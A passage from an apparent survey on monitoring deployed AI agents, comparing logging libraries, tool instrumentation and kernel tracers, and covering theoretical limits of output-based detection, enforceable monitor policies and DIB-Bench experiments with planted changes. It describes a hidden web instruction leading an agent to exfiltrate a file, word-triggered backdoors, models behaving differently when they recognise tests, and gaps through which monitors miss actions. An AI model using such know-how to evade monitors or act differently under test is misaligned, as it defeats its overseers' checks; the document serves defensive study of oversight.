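An in-deployment library attaches itself to the framework's own functions when the application starts, which removes the need to wrap each tool. The auditing engine from Wang and colleagues has a layer like this, which detects model calls, tool execution and changes of workflow step in each framework and translates them into a common format, but somebody has to maintain a translation for every framework.

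In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) describe a working example from IBM, a system of six agents that help engineers query and chart data about computer systems. At start-up, five of the agents load a library that records their model and tool calls. The sixth, which generates API schemas for new data sources, is not listed among them. Each of the five writes its own log, so anyone who wants to follow a request from one agent to another has to join the logs afterwards. Siddharth and colleagues note that if the agents passed a shared trace number to each other, people could follow a request directly.

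Logging libraries that attach to functions in an agent's framework commonly send their records in the background, which keeps the delay small. It also means the agent keeps running if the log server is down, and a crash can destroy unsent records. Like wrappers, these libraries don't record what subprocesses do. An update to the framework can also move or rename a function that the library was attached to. The agent then works normally, but calls to that function are missing from the log.

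### A refund in OpenTelemetry records

A library's records are more useful if other tools can read them. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for records of what software does, represents each timed step as a *span*. Spans from the same request share a trace number, and each span names its parent, the step that it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out common names for the steps of an agent. The kettle refund could produce four:

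| Span | Parent | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | None | The agent's name, the conversation's number |
| `chat`, followed by the model's name | The agent span | The model requested, the model that answered, token counts, why the model stopped |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | The agent span | The tool's name, start and end times, success or error |
| `chat`, followed by the model's name | The agent span | As for the earlier call, now for the reply to the customer |

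OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses the same kind of span for a model call whether it ends in a reply or a tool request. A request for a refund and its execution are therefore separate spans, linked by the trace ID and the parent span. If the model requests two refunds at once, this link doesn't show which execution belongs to which request, so the library should also record each tool call's ID.

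A library that follows the conventions leaves out the messages unless the shop chooses to record them. By default, the span for the first model call would show that the model ran and how many tokens it used, but not its request for $400. The provider's name can also be wrong, because several companies offer services that imitate OpenAI's interface. OpenTelemetry says that the recorded name is only the instrumentation's best knowledge.

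OpenTelemetry's conventions were still in development in May 2026, according to a history by the database company Greptime (2026). Version 1.37 renamed the provider field, version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 required the tool's name in the title of a tool span. OpenTelemetry says existing libraries should not switch to the new version by default. A deployment that uses two libraries may therefore record the same field under two names, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other, even though the monitor captured them.

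The spans record which step belonged to which, but not on whose authority the agent acted. OpenTelemetry can carry a number identifying that authority, but Mishra and Sharad prove that there is no general way to recover it from logs that lack it.

### Instrumentation inside the tools

The shop can also put the monitor in the service that receives the call. If the shop runs its own refund service, that service can log each request it handles. Mishra and Sharad call this in-service instrumentation and value it for its detail, since the service has exact information about what the request did. It can record the amount, the order, the credentials and the change in the database.

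This design can catch refunds that bypass the other monitors. The refund service records every call, including those from a subprocess, a forgotten script or a member of staff. It usually lacks the conversation, so its records don't show why the agent requested a $400 refund. But a refund service with access to the order database could reject any refund that exceeds the price, regardless of the caller.

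The extra delay is roughly the time it takes to write one more record. If the service writes the refund and the record in a single database transaction, a failure to write either one cancels both. If it sends the record to a separate log afterwards, a logging failure can leave a refund with no record.

The shop can do this only for services it controls. It can't add code to the payment company's servers, so it has to rely on the records the company provides. An agent that writes directly to the order database bypasses the refund service, and so does a staff member who uses the payment company's website.

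Records from inside a tool are especially useful for checking another monitor. Say the refund service logs 1,000 refunds in a week and the gateway logs 940 of them. The shop then knows that 60 refunds bypassed the gateway, and it can check whether they came from staff or from an agent that should have used it.

### Tracing from the operating-system kernel

A program must make a *system call* to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. A monitor that tracks these calls doesn't depend on the agent's framework to report anything. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) compares ways to monitor system calls on Linux. With ptrace, a separate program intercepts each call and inspects its arguments, which is precise but can slow the machine through frequent switching between programs. With eBPF,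 small programs run inside the kernel itself and avoid most of the switching. A third mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls but provides little information about their meaning.

Kernel records of system calls don't include the conversation that led to them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to supply that context with two streams of eBPF records. For the first, a probe on the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic copies each prompt before encryption and each reply after decryption, so AgentSight can read the conversation without a proxy or any change to the agent. The second stream records system calls, and a filter in the kernel keeps only those made by the agent and its descendant processes.

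AgentSight then has to work out which system calls followed from which reply. Suppose that the model tells the agent to run a script called refund.py. AgentSight looks for three signs that a new process belongs to that reply:

1. The process descends from the agent.
2. It starts shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. Something in the reply, here the name refund.py, reappears in the arguments of a system call.

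A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

Zheng and colleagues timed the coding agent Claude Code on three jobs, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a program, an average of 2.9%. The 4.9% is 1.1 seconds in a job of about 23 seconds. With only three runs per condition and no reported spread, a good part of that difference could come from variation in how fast the model answered. The second model's analysis runs separately, so these times are a poor measure of the resources it uses.

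The AgentSight paper also describes three cases. In the first, a web page with a hidden instruction led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In the second case, a research agent kept repeating the same faulty search, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, AgentSight recorded 3,153 events from six coding agents and showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked. These are plausible uses, but three chosen cases can't show how often AgentSight misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

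eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight* documentation, from the open-source group that maintains the tool, lists several practical limits. The probes need administrator rights. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js contain their own copy of the encryption functions, so AgentSight has to find that copy before it can read anything. It can't trace the code editor Cursor with eBPF at all. Without administrator rights, its live view falls back to process snapshots and the session files that the agents write themselves. The display still works, but part of the evidence now comes from the agent.

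According to eunomia-bpf, the tool saves a recording by default in the directory where the user started it, and the recording may contain prompts, replies and the headers of network requests. A shop that wants to use recordings as evidence should send them somewhere the agent can't write. The tool can also export model calls as OpenTelemetry spans, which the shop can compare with the spans from its own library.

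When a kernel tracer of this kind fails, the agent keeps running, because the tracer only observes. The tracer also records activity only on the machines it runs on. If the refund service is on another server, AgentSight can record the request that leaves the shop's machine but nothing that happens on that server.

### Mistaken links and delayed effects

AgentSight's three signs are still circumstantial evidence. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, point out that a tool call in an agent's log doesn't prove that the command ran, and that a process in the kernel's log doesn't show which agent requested it. Their system links a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits, and it labels even that link as an inference.

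That policy works when the records are complete. In Wong and Chen's tests, the system correctly declined to choose when it had recorded several candidates. But when a record was missing, it could find a single candidate and link the wrong one. For example, two refund agents might run the same script at the same moment, and the monitor might record only one of the two processes. That process would then look like the only match for either agent. A shop trying to find out which agent overpaid would be worse off with a wrong match than with no match. AgentSight presumably has the same problem, since its time window wouldn't distinguish two agents that act within the same half-second.

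ExecWeave's records can be incomplete because its portable collector doesn't use kernel probes. It inspects the machine at intervals and misses processes that start and finish between inspections. It also slowed down the three workloads that Wong and Chen tested on Linux, with median increases in running time ranging from 62.3% to 408.8%. Its advantage is that it also runs on Windows and macOS.

AgentSight can fail to link effects that come much later to the conversation that caused them. Suppose the refund agent writes a script that retries failed payments and schedules it to run every night at midnight. The system's scheduler, which doesn't descend from the agent's process, starts the script hours after the model's reply, so neither AgentSight's filter nor its time window will connect the payment with the conversation.

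*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a number to each new prompt. A process that handles the prompt carries the number, its child processes inherit it, and any file it writes receives it. Any other process that later opens or runs the file also takes on the number. The midnight payment would then carry the number of the conversation that created the script.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks, one with a scheduled job and one in which an instruction left in a file affected a later session. AgentLoupe traced both to their origin. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would have failed on both. That seems right, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. They also haven't measured how often the numbers spread to unrelated processes or fail to reach related ones. Spread to unrelated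 processes is a particular worry on a busy server, where a single shared file could tie hundreds of processes to one complaint.

A repeat measurement of running time used five runs per job and a newer version of Claude Code. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, close to the original figures. AgentLoupe added 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, and most of the extra time came from spreading the numbers. With that part switched off, compiling appeared to be 0.1% faster than with no monitor, which suggests that differences of a few percent are hard to measure.

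In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) also follow effects through files, but without reading the model's traffic. They ran a prepared task in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated program on the same machine later read. Langfuse, a widely used tool that records what an application reports about itself, recorded none of the later steps. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the tool and two kinds of processor. Every run repeated the same chain, so the result is good evidence of reliability on that chain but little evidence of reliability on others.

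Agent-Warden can't connect the chain to a prompt. It loses its markers after a restart and misses memory-mapped files, which programs read and write as if they were part of memory. It added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of a test that only started processes and handled files. A real agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so the percentage would probably be lower in use.

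### Fail-open and fail-closed in practice

A monitor's position usually determines what happens by default when the monitor fails. If the only route to the payment company runs through a sidecar, refunds stop when the sidecar does. A kernel tracer or a library that logs in the background sits beside the route, so refunds continue if it fails. The shop can change either default by giving the agent a direct route for emergencies, or by having the framework check that the tracer is running before issuing a refund.

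What the agent may do when the monitor fails should usually depend on the action. The shop loses little by letting the agent look up orders unmonitored, and customers would notice if the agent couldn't. Refunds can wait an hour, so the shop can hold them. It might even let refunds under $20 through and hold the rest, as long as that rule doesn't depend on the failed monitor.

Designers have to decide what the framework does when the monitor is slow, as well as when it is broken. If the framework waits two seconds for the monitor's result and then goes ahead, the design is fail-open whenever the monitor takes longer, which is most likely when the shop is busiest.

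Failing closed can cause an action to be repeated. For example, a gateway might forward a refund request, then crash after the payment company pays but before passing on the result. The agent receives an error and tries again, and the customer gets the money twice. The shop can prevent this by attaching a unique number to each refund, if the payment company agrees to ignore repeats. The gateway should also write one record before it forwards the call and another when the result arrives. If only the first record exists, the outcome is unknown, a value that Mishra and Sharad include in their format alongside success and failure.

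### The designs compared

An asterisk marks an entry that depends on how the shop or the provider configures the monitor.

| Design | What it sees | Coverage | Integrity of records | Timing | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-run checks | Requests, replies, raw reasoning and activations; not the shop's tools | The provider's own service only* | The shop can't alter them; the provider can | Before the reply or later* | Separate from the shop, but not from the model's maker |
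| Gateway | Model traffic or tool calls of many agents* | Complete only with forced routing* | Outside the agent's process; the shop's administrators can alter them* | Blocks or only records* | Run by the shop, often by a team other than the agent's* |
| Sidecar | One application's traffic; content only if it can decrypt it* | Complete only with forced routing* | A separate process, safe if the agent has no rights over it* | Blocks or only records* | Run by the shop |
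| Wrapper | Arguments, results and the application's own data* | Wrapped calls only* | Code in the agent's process may be able to alter them | Before and after the call* | Usually written by the agent's developers |
| Library | The framework's model and tool calls; messages if switched on* | What the framework reports; no subprocesses | Code in the agent's process may be able to alter them | Mostly afterwards* | Usually installed by the agent's developers |
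| Tool instrumentation | The request and its effect; rarely the conversation* | Every caller of that tool, but no other tool | Outside the agent; the tool's owner can alter them | During the call or afterwards* | Depends on who owns the tool |
| Kernel tracing | Processes, files and connections; model traffic if it finds the encryption functions* | Traced machines only; delayed effects only in some tools* | Outside the agent, if the agent lacks administrator rights and can't write to the log* | Records during the action without blocking it | Run by whoever administers the machine |

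## What theory says about monitors that see only behaviour

A monitor that sees only behaviour has limits even if nobody bypasses it and it never loses a record. Some limits concern detection, such as whether a system's outputs can reveal that somebody has changed it. Others concern prevention, because there are rules that no monitor can enforce by intervening.

### How well outputs can reveal a change

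Suppose the shop has updated its refund agent from version A to version B and wants to know whether the update changed the agent's behaviour. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how well anyone can distinguish A from B by their outputs. The proof treats the agent as a whole stack, including the model, system prompt, tools and supporting software, so the change can be in any of these.

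The proof measures the difference between A and B by *total variation distance*. For a given request, this is the largest difference, over all sets of outputs, between A's and B's probabilities of giving an output in the set. If A always refunds $40 for a certain complaint, while B refunds $40 nine times in ten and $400 otherwise, the distance is 0.1. The distance is zero when A and B give the same outputs with the same probabilities, and one when they have no possible outputs in common. Su and colleagues use ε for the average of this distance over the requests a tester might send, weighted by how likely the tester is to send each one.

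A test, in this setting, is any rule that examines N requests with their outputs and declares the system changed or unchanged. Its *distinguishing advantage* is the probability that it declares B changed minus the probability that it wrongly declares A changed. For N independent samples,

advantage ≤ N × ε.

If N × ε is 0.1 and the tester accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the test can detect the change at most 15% of the time. If ε is zero, the test flags B as changed exactly as often as it flags A, for any N.

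The proof has three steps:

1. To produce one sample, the tester picks a request at random and records it with the output. The requests come from the same distribution for both systems, so the distributions of samples from A and from B are exactly ε apart.
2. Take N independent samples from A and replace them with samples from B, one at a time. Each replacement shifts the distribution of the whole collection by at most ε, so all N together shift it by at most N × ε.
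3. A test declares "changed" for some set of possible collections. The probability of that set can't shift by more than the distance between the two distributions.

Any test that works from the same N samples has the same limit on performance, whether it is a keyword search or a powerful language model. A better judge can at most get closer to that limit, but in Su and colleagues' experiments, stronger judges accepted more of the altered systems.

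Su and colleagues also prove that, conversely, if ε is above zero, some test can tell A from B with an error probability of at most δ, given (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) samples. But for an ε of 1/10,000 and an error probability of 5%, that is about 740 million samples. The test also counts how often the outputs fall in the set where A and B differ most, so the tester has to know that set beforehand, which someone looking for an unknown fault does not.

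The number is so large because it has to cover the changes that are hardest to detect, such as an agent that used to approve 50% of borderline complaints and now approves 50.01%. A fault that produces an output that A would never give is much easier to find.

### A fault that one request in 10,000 triggers

Suppose the shop once printed an eight-character voucher code on a leaflet, and the updated agent refunds ten times the price whenever a customer quotes that code. One request in 10,000 contains the code. The distance between A and B is one on those requests and zero on all others, so ε is 1/10,000.

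An evaluator draws 1,000 test prompts at random from real traffic. The probability that at least one of them contains the code is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. The bound gives 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 10%, so in this case it is nearly exact. The evaluator would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the fault even once. A deployment-side monitor that processes a million real requests can expect about 100 cases. With N × ε at 100, the bound no longer restricts anything, since no advantage can exceed one.

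But the monitor also has to recognise the cases it encounters. If the agent misstates the amount to the customer, as in the kettle case, a monitor that reads only the conversation will process all 100 overpayments without flagging any. ε therefore has to be calculated from what the monitor records. Leaving a field out of the record can only make A and B look more alike, and if they differ only in that field, ε drops to zero. That would happen with Mishra and Sharad's recorder, which has no standard field for amounts.

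A monitor that does record amounts may still raise far more false alarms than real ones. If its check wrongly flags one ordinary refund in 1,000, a million requests will produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 100 overpayments, and a reviewer will have to read about eleven alerts for each real case.

An evaluator who invents the complaints may never trigger the fault. If no invented complaint contains the code, ε is zero on that test set, and running it a thousand times won't reveal the fault. Su and colleagues show that this can happen with any finite test set, because one can always construct a changed system that gives the same outputs on every question in it. This result is weak by itself, since it doesn't show that such changes occur in practice or do harm. Comparing the components' hashes could reveal the change without sampling any outputs, but somebody with access to the components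 has to supply the hashes.

The same reasoning applies to a model that recognises tests. If B recognises every question in the set as a test, and behaves exactly like A whenever it recognises a test, then ε is zero on that set no matter how B behaves with customers.

### Samples that depend on each other

The bound assumes that the N requests are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but real requests often aren't. If somebody posts the voucher code on a bargain-hunters' forum, most of a year's cases may arrive in one weekend. The yearly average is still one in 10,000, but an evaluator who samples in any other week is drawing from traffic that hardly ever contains the code. A monitor that runs all year will cover that weekend. This is probably a better argument for continuous monitoring than the number of requests it covers.

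Agents that remember earlier messages cause a different problem. Suppose B overpays only on the third refund in a conversation. Then ε is zero for an evaluator who sends single requests, but not for one who holds longer conversations. The bound still applies if each conversation counts as one sample, but then 1,000 conversations are only 1,000 samples, even if they contain 20,000 messages. Kaplan counted 180 reworded prompts as 30 independent units for much the same reason.

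### Choosing the next question from the last answer

Instead of sampling at random, an evaluator can test adaptively, using each answer to help choose the next question. Su and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover adaptive testing, which they leave to future work. They do remark that finding a triggered fault should take at least 1/ρ questions on average, where ρ is the share of inputs that trigger it. That seems slightly too strong, since an evaluator who searches 10,000 possible inputs for a single trigger without repeats needs about 5,000 questions on average, rather than 10,000. The estimate also assumes that nothing guides the search.

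Adaptive testing helps when the answers contain hints of the fault. If B overpays by hundreds of dollars on one old voucher and by a few cents on every other old voucher, an evaluator who notices the small errors will test more old vouchers. Test questions will then trigger the fault far more often than real traffic does.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers is no better than writing the whole list in advance when B behaves exactly like A except on the trigger. Every answer before the first hit is one that A would also have given, so it reveals nothing about where the trigger is. An eight-character code made of letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values. An evaluator has almost no chance of guessing it, but customers with the leaflet keep typing it in.

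Information from outside the outputs can make the search easy. If the shop gives the evaluator a list of its 300 old voucher codes, the evaluator will find the fault within 300 questions. Evaluators therefore have a practical reason to ask for documentation and source code, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, even when they can't have the weights.

### Two histories behind one log

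A complete log can also fail to show whether the agent had authority to act as it did. Suppose a clerk has told the agent to settle complaints with refunds of up to $50, and a manager has told it to handle a product recall with refunds of up to $500. The log shows that the agent refunded $400. This broke the limit if the agent was acting on the clerk's instruction, but not if it was acting on the manager's. The log would look the same in both cases unless it identified the instruction.

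To illustrate the problem, Mishra and Sharad use six events from an agent that holds two grants of authority at once. The agent uses Drive (file storage), Slack (workplace chat) and Confluence (a shared wiki), and its actions belong to two traces, here called X and Y.

| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | X |
| 2 | Read a message in Slack | Y |
| 3 | Read a file in Drive | X |
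| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | Y |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | Y |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | X |

The example assigns the events in two ways. In one, the first grant covers everything in trace X, and in the other, it covers everything the agent did in Drive. As printed, both rules pick out events 1, 3 and 6, so they are the same assignment and the example fails. An easy repair is to have the first grant cover the four reads and the second cover the post and the write. The log would then contain the same six lines as it would if each grant had covered one trace.

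The general proof applies to any log in which no field depends on the grant. Moving one event from the first grant to the second leaves such a log unchanged, so two different assignments fit it, and no method that uses only the log can determine which is true. Statisticians call such an assignment *non-identifiable*.

The proof comes close to restating its premise, so its practical importance depends on how often logs lack a field showing which grant the agent used. The problem disappears if the shop gives the agent separate credentials for each grant and logs which ones it used. It remains if the agent uses one service account for everything, which is simpler to set up. The proof rules out a method that always works, but an investigator may still guess correctly from the timing or content of the request.

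Trace IDs are a poor substitute for a record of which grant of authority each action was taken under. Mishra and Sharad simulated three kinds of workflow under deliberately difficult conditions. The actions under a single grant split into a median of 35 causally unconnected groups in one workflow and 55 in another, but formed one group in the third. Session IDs have similar weaknesses, since a retry can open a new session under the same grant, and an agent that hands work to another may start a session with no link to the original.

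The monitor therefore has to record, at the time of the action, whose authority the agent used. That record still doesn't show whether the manager wanted that particular refund or whether something the agent had read steered it into paying.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

A monitor that blocks overpayments doesn't have to detect whether the agent has changed, and it can stop the voucher fault the first time it occurs. The N × ε bound doesn't apply to such a monitor, but the monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rule.

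In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out those limits for monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far in the current run. It doesn't know what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that it can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A safety property meets three conditions:

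1. It is possible to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

These follow from the monitor's position. It observes only one run. It can't allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop before then. It also has to reject a bad run at some point.

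"No refund may exceed the price" is a safety property. "The customer's name must not affect the size of the refund" isn't, because checking it means comparing what the agent did for one customer with what it would have done for another. "Every customer with a valid complaint eventually gets a refund" isn't a safety property either, because the refund might still come no matter how many steps have passed. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

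Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. "Every valid complaint leads to a refund within 14 days" is a safety property because a run breaks it at a definite moment. Halting the agent doesn't prevent the violation, because the deadline still passes and a halted agent can't issue the refund. To enforce a rule, a monitor has to control the events that could break it, but it can only observe the passage of time.

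Schneider also considers monitors that refuse a step and notify the program so that it can try something else. Most agent frameworks treat a rejected tool call this way. Letting monitors do this instead of halting the program doesn't enlarge the set of rules they can enforce. Monitors can also be combined, so if a wrapper enforces one rule and a gateway enforces another, the agent has to satisfy both.

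When a rule isn't enforceable, the shop can enforce a stricter one that implies it. For instance, to keep customers' records from influencing the agent's messages to outsiders, it could forbid all such messages once the agent has read a record. The monitor will then also block many harmless messages. An agent that never does anything breaks no safety rule, so perfect compliance is not by itself a strong reason to choose a monitor.

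### Holding actions and releasing them later

Five years later, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker) showed that more powerful monitors can enforce more than safety properties. Their monitor, an *edit automaton*, can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions of its own, so it can hold an action while the program continues as if the action had succeeded. The monitor releases the held actions only if later steps complete a valid sequence.

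For example, the shop might require the agent to follow every payment with a message to the customer that states the same amount. A payment with no message breaks this rule, but a matching message sent later fixes the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. If a halting monitor stops the agent at the payment request, no customer ever gets a refund, but if it lets the payment through, the agent may then send the wrong message or none. An edit automaton holds the $400 payment until the agent writes to the customer. When the message states $40, the automaton releases neither the payment nor the message.

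Ligatti and colleagues set two requirements for enforcement. *Soundness* means everything the monitor releases obeys the rule. *Transparency* means the monitor leaves a run unchanged if it already obeys the rule, so a monitor can't succeed by blocking everything. They prove that edit automata can meet both for a class of rules called *renewal properties*, provided that a program can decide whether any finite run is valid and that doing nothing is valid. Under a renewal property, a run that never ends is valid exactly when it keeps returning to a valid state. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is any rule that requires a series of complete transactions, such as a payment with its matching message.

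Even this larger class leaves out some ordinary rules. Ligatti and colleagues consider a program that must eventually close everything it opens. The program obeys this rule, but it always opens the next item before closing the last, so there is never a moment when everything is closed. A monitor that waits for such a moment will hold back the program's actions forever. A busy refund agent could get into the same state if at least one payment is always waiting for its message. The shop can avoid this by checking each order as a separate run, as long as the sequence of actions across different orders doesn't matter.

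The more serious practical limit is that the monitor has to keep the agent going without performing the action. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the recipient's reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide that the email should never have been sent. Likewise, if the refund agent's message has to include the payment company's confirmation number, the monitor has to decide on the payment before it sees the message, as a halting monitor would.

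### Correct events and complete mediation

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that look for security flaws in websites. A "contract" lists the permitted targets, the permitted and forbidden kinds of action, a total budget and where the agent may send declared kinds of information. In the paper's example, the agent may only fetch pages from a client's site, up to 10,000 times. If a permitted page redirects the agent to another company's domain, the monitor refuses the next request.

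Their main theorem is that the sequence of actions the monitor lets through satisfies the contract, whatever the agent proposes. The proof is by induction. The empty sequence satisfies the contract, and the monitor adds an action only if the sequence still satisfies it afterwards. The theorem makes no assumption about the model, which could be faulty or even malicious. For an organisation with only black-box access, this is about the best guarantee theory can offer.

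David and colleagues had their proof checked in Lean, but the result holds only if every relevant action reaches the monitor before it takes effect and the monitor receives a correct description of each one. Lean can't check either assumption about a real deployment. *Kairos* sets similar conditions for its hold-and-release monitor: the monitored channels must be the only ways out, the host machine must be sound, and the model's provider must not be working with the attacker. The last condition is needed because the connection to the provider doesn't count as a monitored channel.

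Incorrect descriptions may be harder to notice than missing ones. If the refund tool takes amounts in dollars and the monitor reads them as cents, the monitor will treat a $400 refund as a $4 one and allow it. The theorem still holds, but only for the refund as the monitor read it. A rule can also miss actions that have the effect it was meant to prevent. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

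A monitor's position limits the descriptions it can produce. David and colleagues note that a monitor in the operating-system kernel can't detect whether an encrypted web request fetches a page or submits a form. It therefore can't enforce a rule that allows one and forbids the other. More generally, a monitor has to treat actions alike if they look identical to it. If it records only a request's destination and type, it can't distinguish a request containing an order number from one containing a customer's card number. A record of actions alone can't distinguish a deliberate overpayment from an accidental one that looks the same.

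Vetting tools in advance cannot fully replace the monitor, because no procedure can determine for every tool whether it will attempt a forbidden action. David and colleagues point out that a tool could attempt such an action exactly when some other computation finishes. Deciding whether the tool ever does so would mean solving the halting problem, which is impossible in general. A cautious check can still approve tools simple enough to analyse and reject the rest.

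Gaps in coverage affect detection and prevention differently. If a monitor misses a random 20% of a million requests, it will still see about 80 of the 100 voucher cases on average, which is more than enough to reveal the fault. But about 20 overpayments will go out unchecked, and the enforcement theorem no longer covers the agent's actions as a whole.

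## Experiments on detecting a changed system

There are theoretical limits on what outputs can reveal about a change, but they don't show how much ordinary tests miss. To measure that, Su and colleagues built DIB-Bench, a benchmark in which they deliberately altered AI systems and counted how often scorers still accepted the answers. DIB stands for "deployment-integrity blindness", their term for a system passing its tests even though somebody has changed one of its parts.

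### Six planted changes

DIB-Bench divides a deployed agent into six components and changes one at a time. Its invented tasks consist of answering questions about a supplied text, allowing or denying requests, choosing between tools, refusing to reveal a secret, and answering planted check questions. Su and colleagues ran 120 tasks under each of seven conditions (six changes and the unchanged system), with three pairs of models and three random seeds, for a total of 7,560 scored examples. Two of the pairs replaced a Qwen2.5 model with a smaller one, and the third replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B.

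Four scorers judged the answers. Two used fixed rules, and the other two were language models, Qwen3-8B (a small open model) and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The table shows the percentage of answers each scorer accepted.

| Component changed | Change | Standard rules | Strict rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.6 | 85.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model | A smaller model runs under the declared name | 95.2 | 72.4 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
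| System prompt | An unauthorised instruction | 95.3 | 81.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Tools | A restricted tool looks safe | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Retrieved documents | Text that overrides the instructions | 89.0 | 67.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Supporting software | A different software description | 97.4 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Postprocessor | Edits to the text after the model writes it | 61.9 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
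| Mean of the six changes | | 88.6 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

Mean acceptance of changed systems rose from 88.6% with the standard rules to 94.1% with GPT-5-nano, and Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators miss more changes. Acceptance of the unchanged system also rose, from 97.6% to 99.7%, so part of the increase comes from GPT-5-nano being more lenient overall. The gap between unchanged and changed systems shrank from 9.0 points with the rules to 5.6 with GPT-5-nano, but widened to 10.6 with Qwen3-8B.

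A rejection from GPT-5-nano was also better evidence of a change than a rejection from the rules. GPT-5-nano rejected changed systems about 20 times as often as the unchanged one (5.9% against 0.3%), while the rules rejected them about five times as often (11.4% against 2.4%). The factor of 20 is very rough because the 0.3% is only about three answers out of 1,080, but the difference still makes it too simple to say that stronger judges detect less.

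The changes were also designed to leave the tested answers correct, so a judge that checks only correctness can rightly accept an answer from a changed system. The shop, however, needs to know whether the system has changed. Su and colleagues therefore also told GPT-5-nano to look for signs that an output came from a system that deviated from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of the answers from the unchanged system and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt, so its flags were useless for telling the two apart.

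Raising the pass mark to 90% didn't work either. Under the strict rules, all six changed systems failed, but so did the unchanged one, which scored only 85.4%.

The scorers detected a change when a task tested the behaviour it affected. Under the standard rules, the altered postprocessor failed every task about secrets and every planted check question, and the altered tool description lowered acceptance to 64% on tasks about choosing a tool. On most other tasks, acceptance stayed near 100%. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with a model less than a quarter of its size was also detectable, especially under the strict rules, which accepted only 38.3% of the smaller model's answers. The swap from Llama to Qwen raised the score from 92.8% to 100%, so a higher score doesn't show that the system is unchanged.

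Su and colleagues also built a version of the voucher fault, a prompt whose harmful instruction takes effect only when a certain word appears. On the ordinary tasks, the altered systems made almost exactly the same decisions as the originals. On 58 prompts that contained the word, 48% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were harmful, compared with 81% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 100% of Qwen2.5-14B's. More capable models may follow such instructions more reliably, though three models are weak evidence for a trend.

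All the altered systems used models with between 1.5 billion and 20 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Su and colleagues designed the changes to pass the test by preserving the system's answers, so the acceptance rates probably overstate how often an accidental change would go undetected.

### Comparing hashes

A hash is a short string computed from a file. In practice, any edit to the file changes the hash. Su and colleagues listed the expected hash of each component in a *manifest* and compared it with the hash of what was running. The comparison flagged every changed system, identified the right component each time, and did not flag the unchanged system.

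That perfect result follows from the set-up, because every planted change altered something listed in the manifest. The experiments that changed unlisted items were more informative. When Su and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which the manifest didn't include, from 0 to 0.7, a third of the outputs changed but all the hashes still matched. Adding an instruction to the chat template, the text that formats a conversation before the model reads it, changed 77.5% of outputs, and again the hashes matched. A harmful instruction placed there passed both the output tests and the hash comparison. Adding the template to the manifest closes that gap, but someone has to think of including it.

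The comparison also flagged harmless changes. Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt and, separately, installed a minor software update. Both changes failed the check, though neither altered any decisions. A team that adjusts its prompt every week will get an alert every week, and someone will have to decide whether the edit mattered. This is manageable if the person who approves the edit also updates the manifest. Otherwise, people will learn to ignore the alerts.

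A match also does not show that the system works well. An agent that was already overpaying customers when the shop compiled its manifest will keep passing the comparison until someone fixes the fault.

The refund shop can hash its own prompt, tool descriptions, documents and software, but not the weights on the provider's servers. For the weights, it has only the model name in the API response, and researchers now study whether such names are accurate.

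### Does the service run the model it advertises?

A company that sells access to a model can save money by answering with a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also mention that a provider may send requests to another version when the advertised one is overloaded. Resellers are probably the most tempted to substitute a cheaper model, because they pass requests on to other companies' models and choose which one receives each request.

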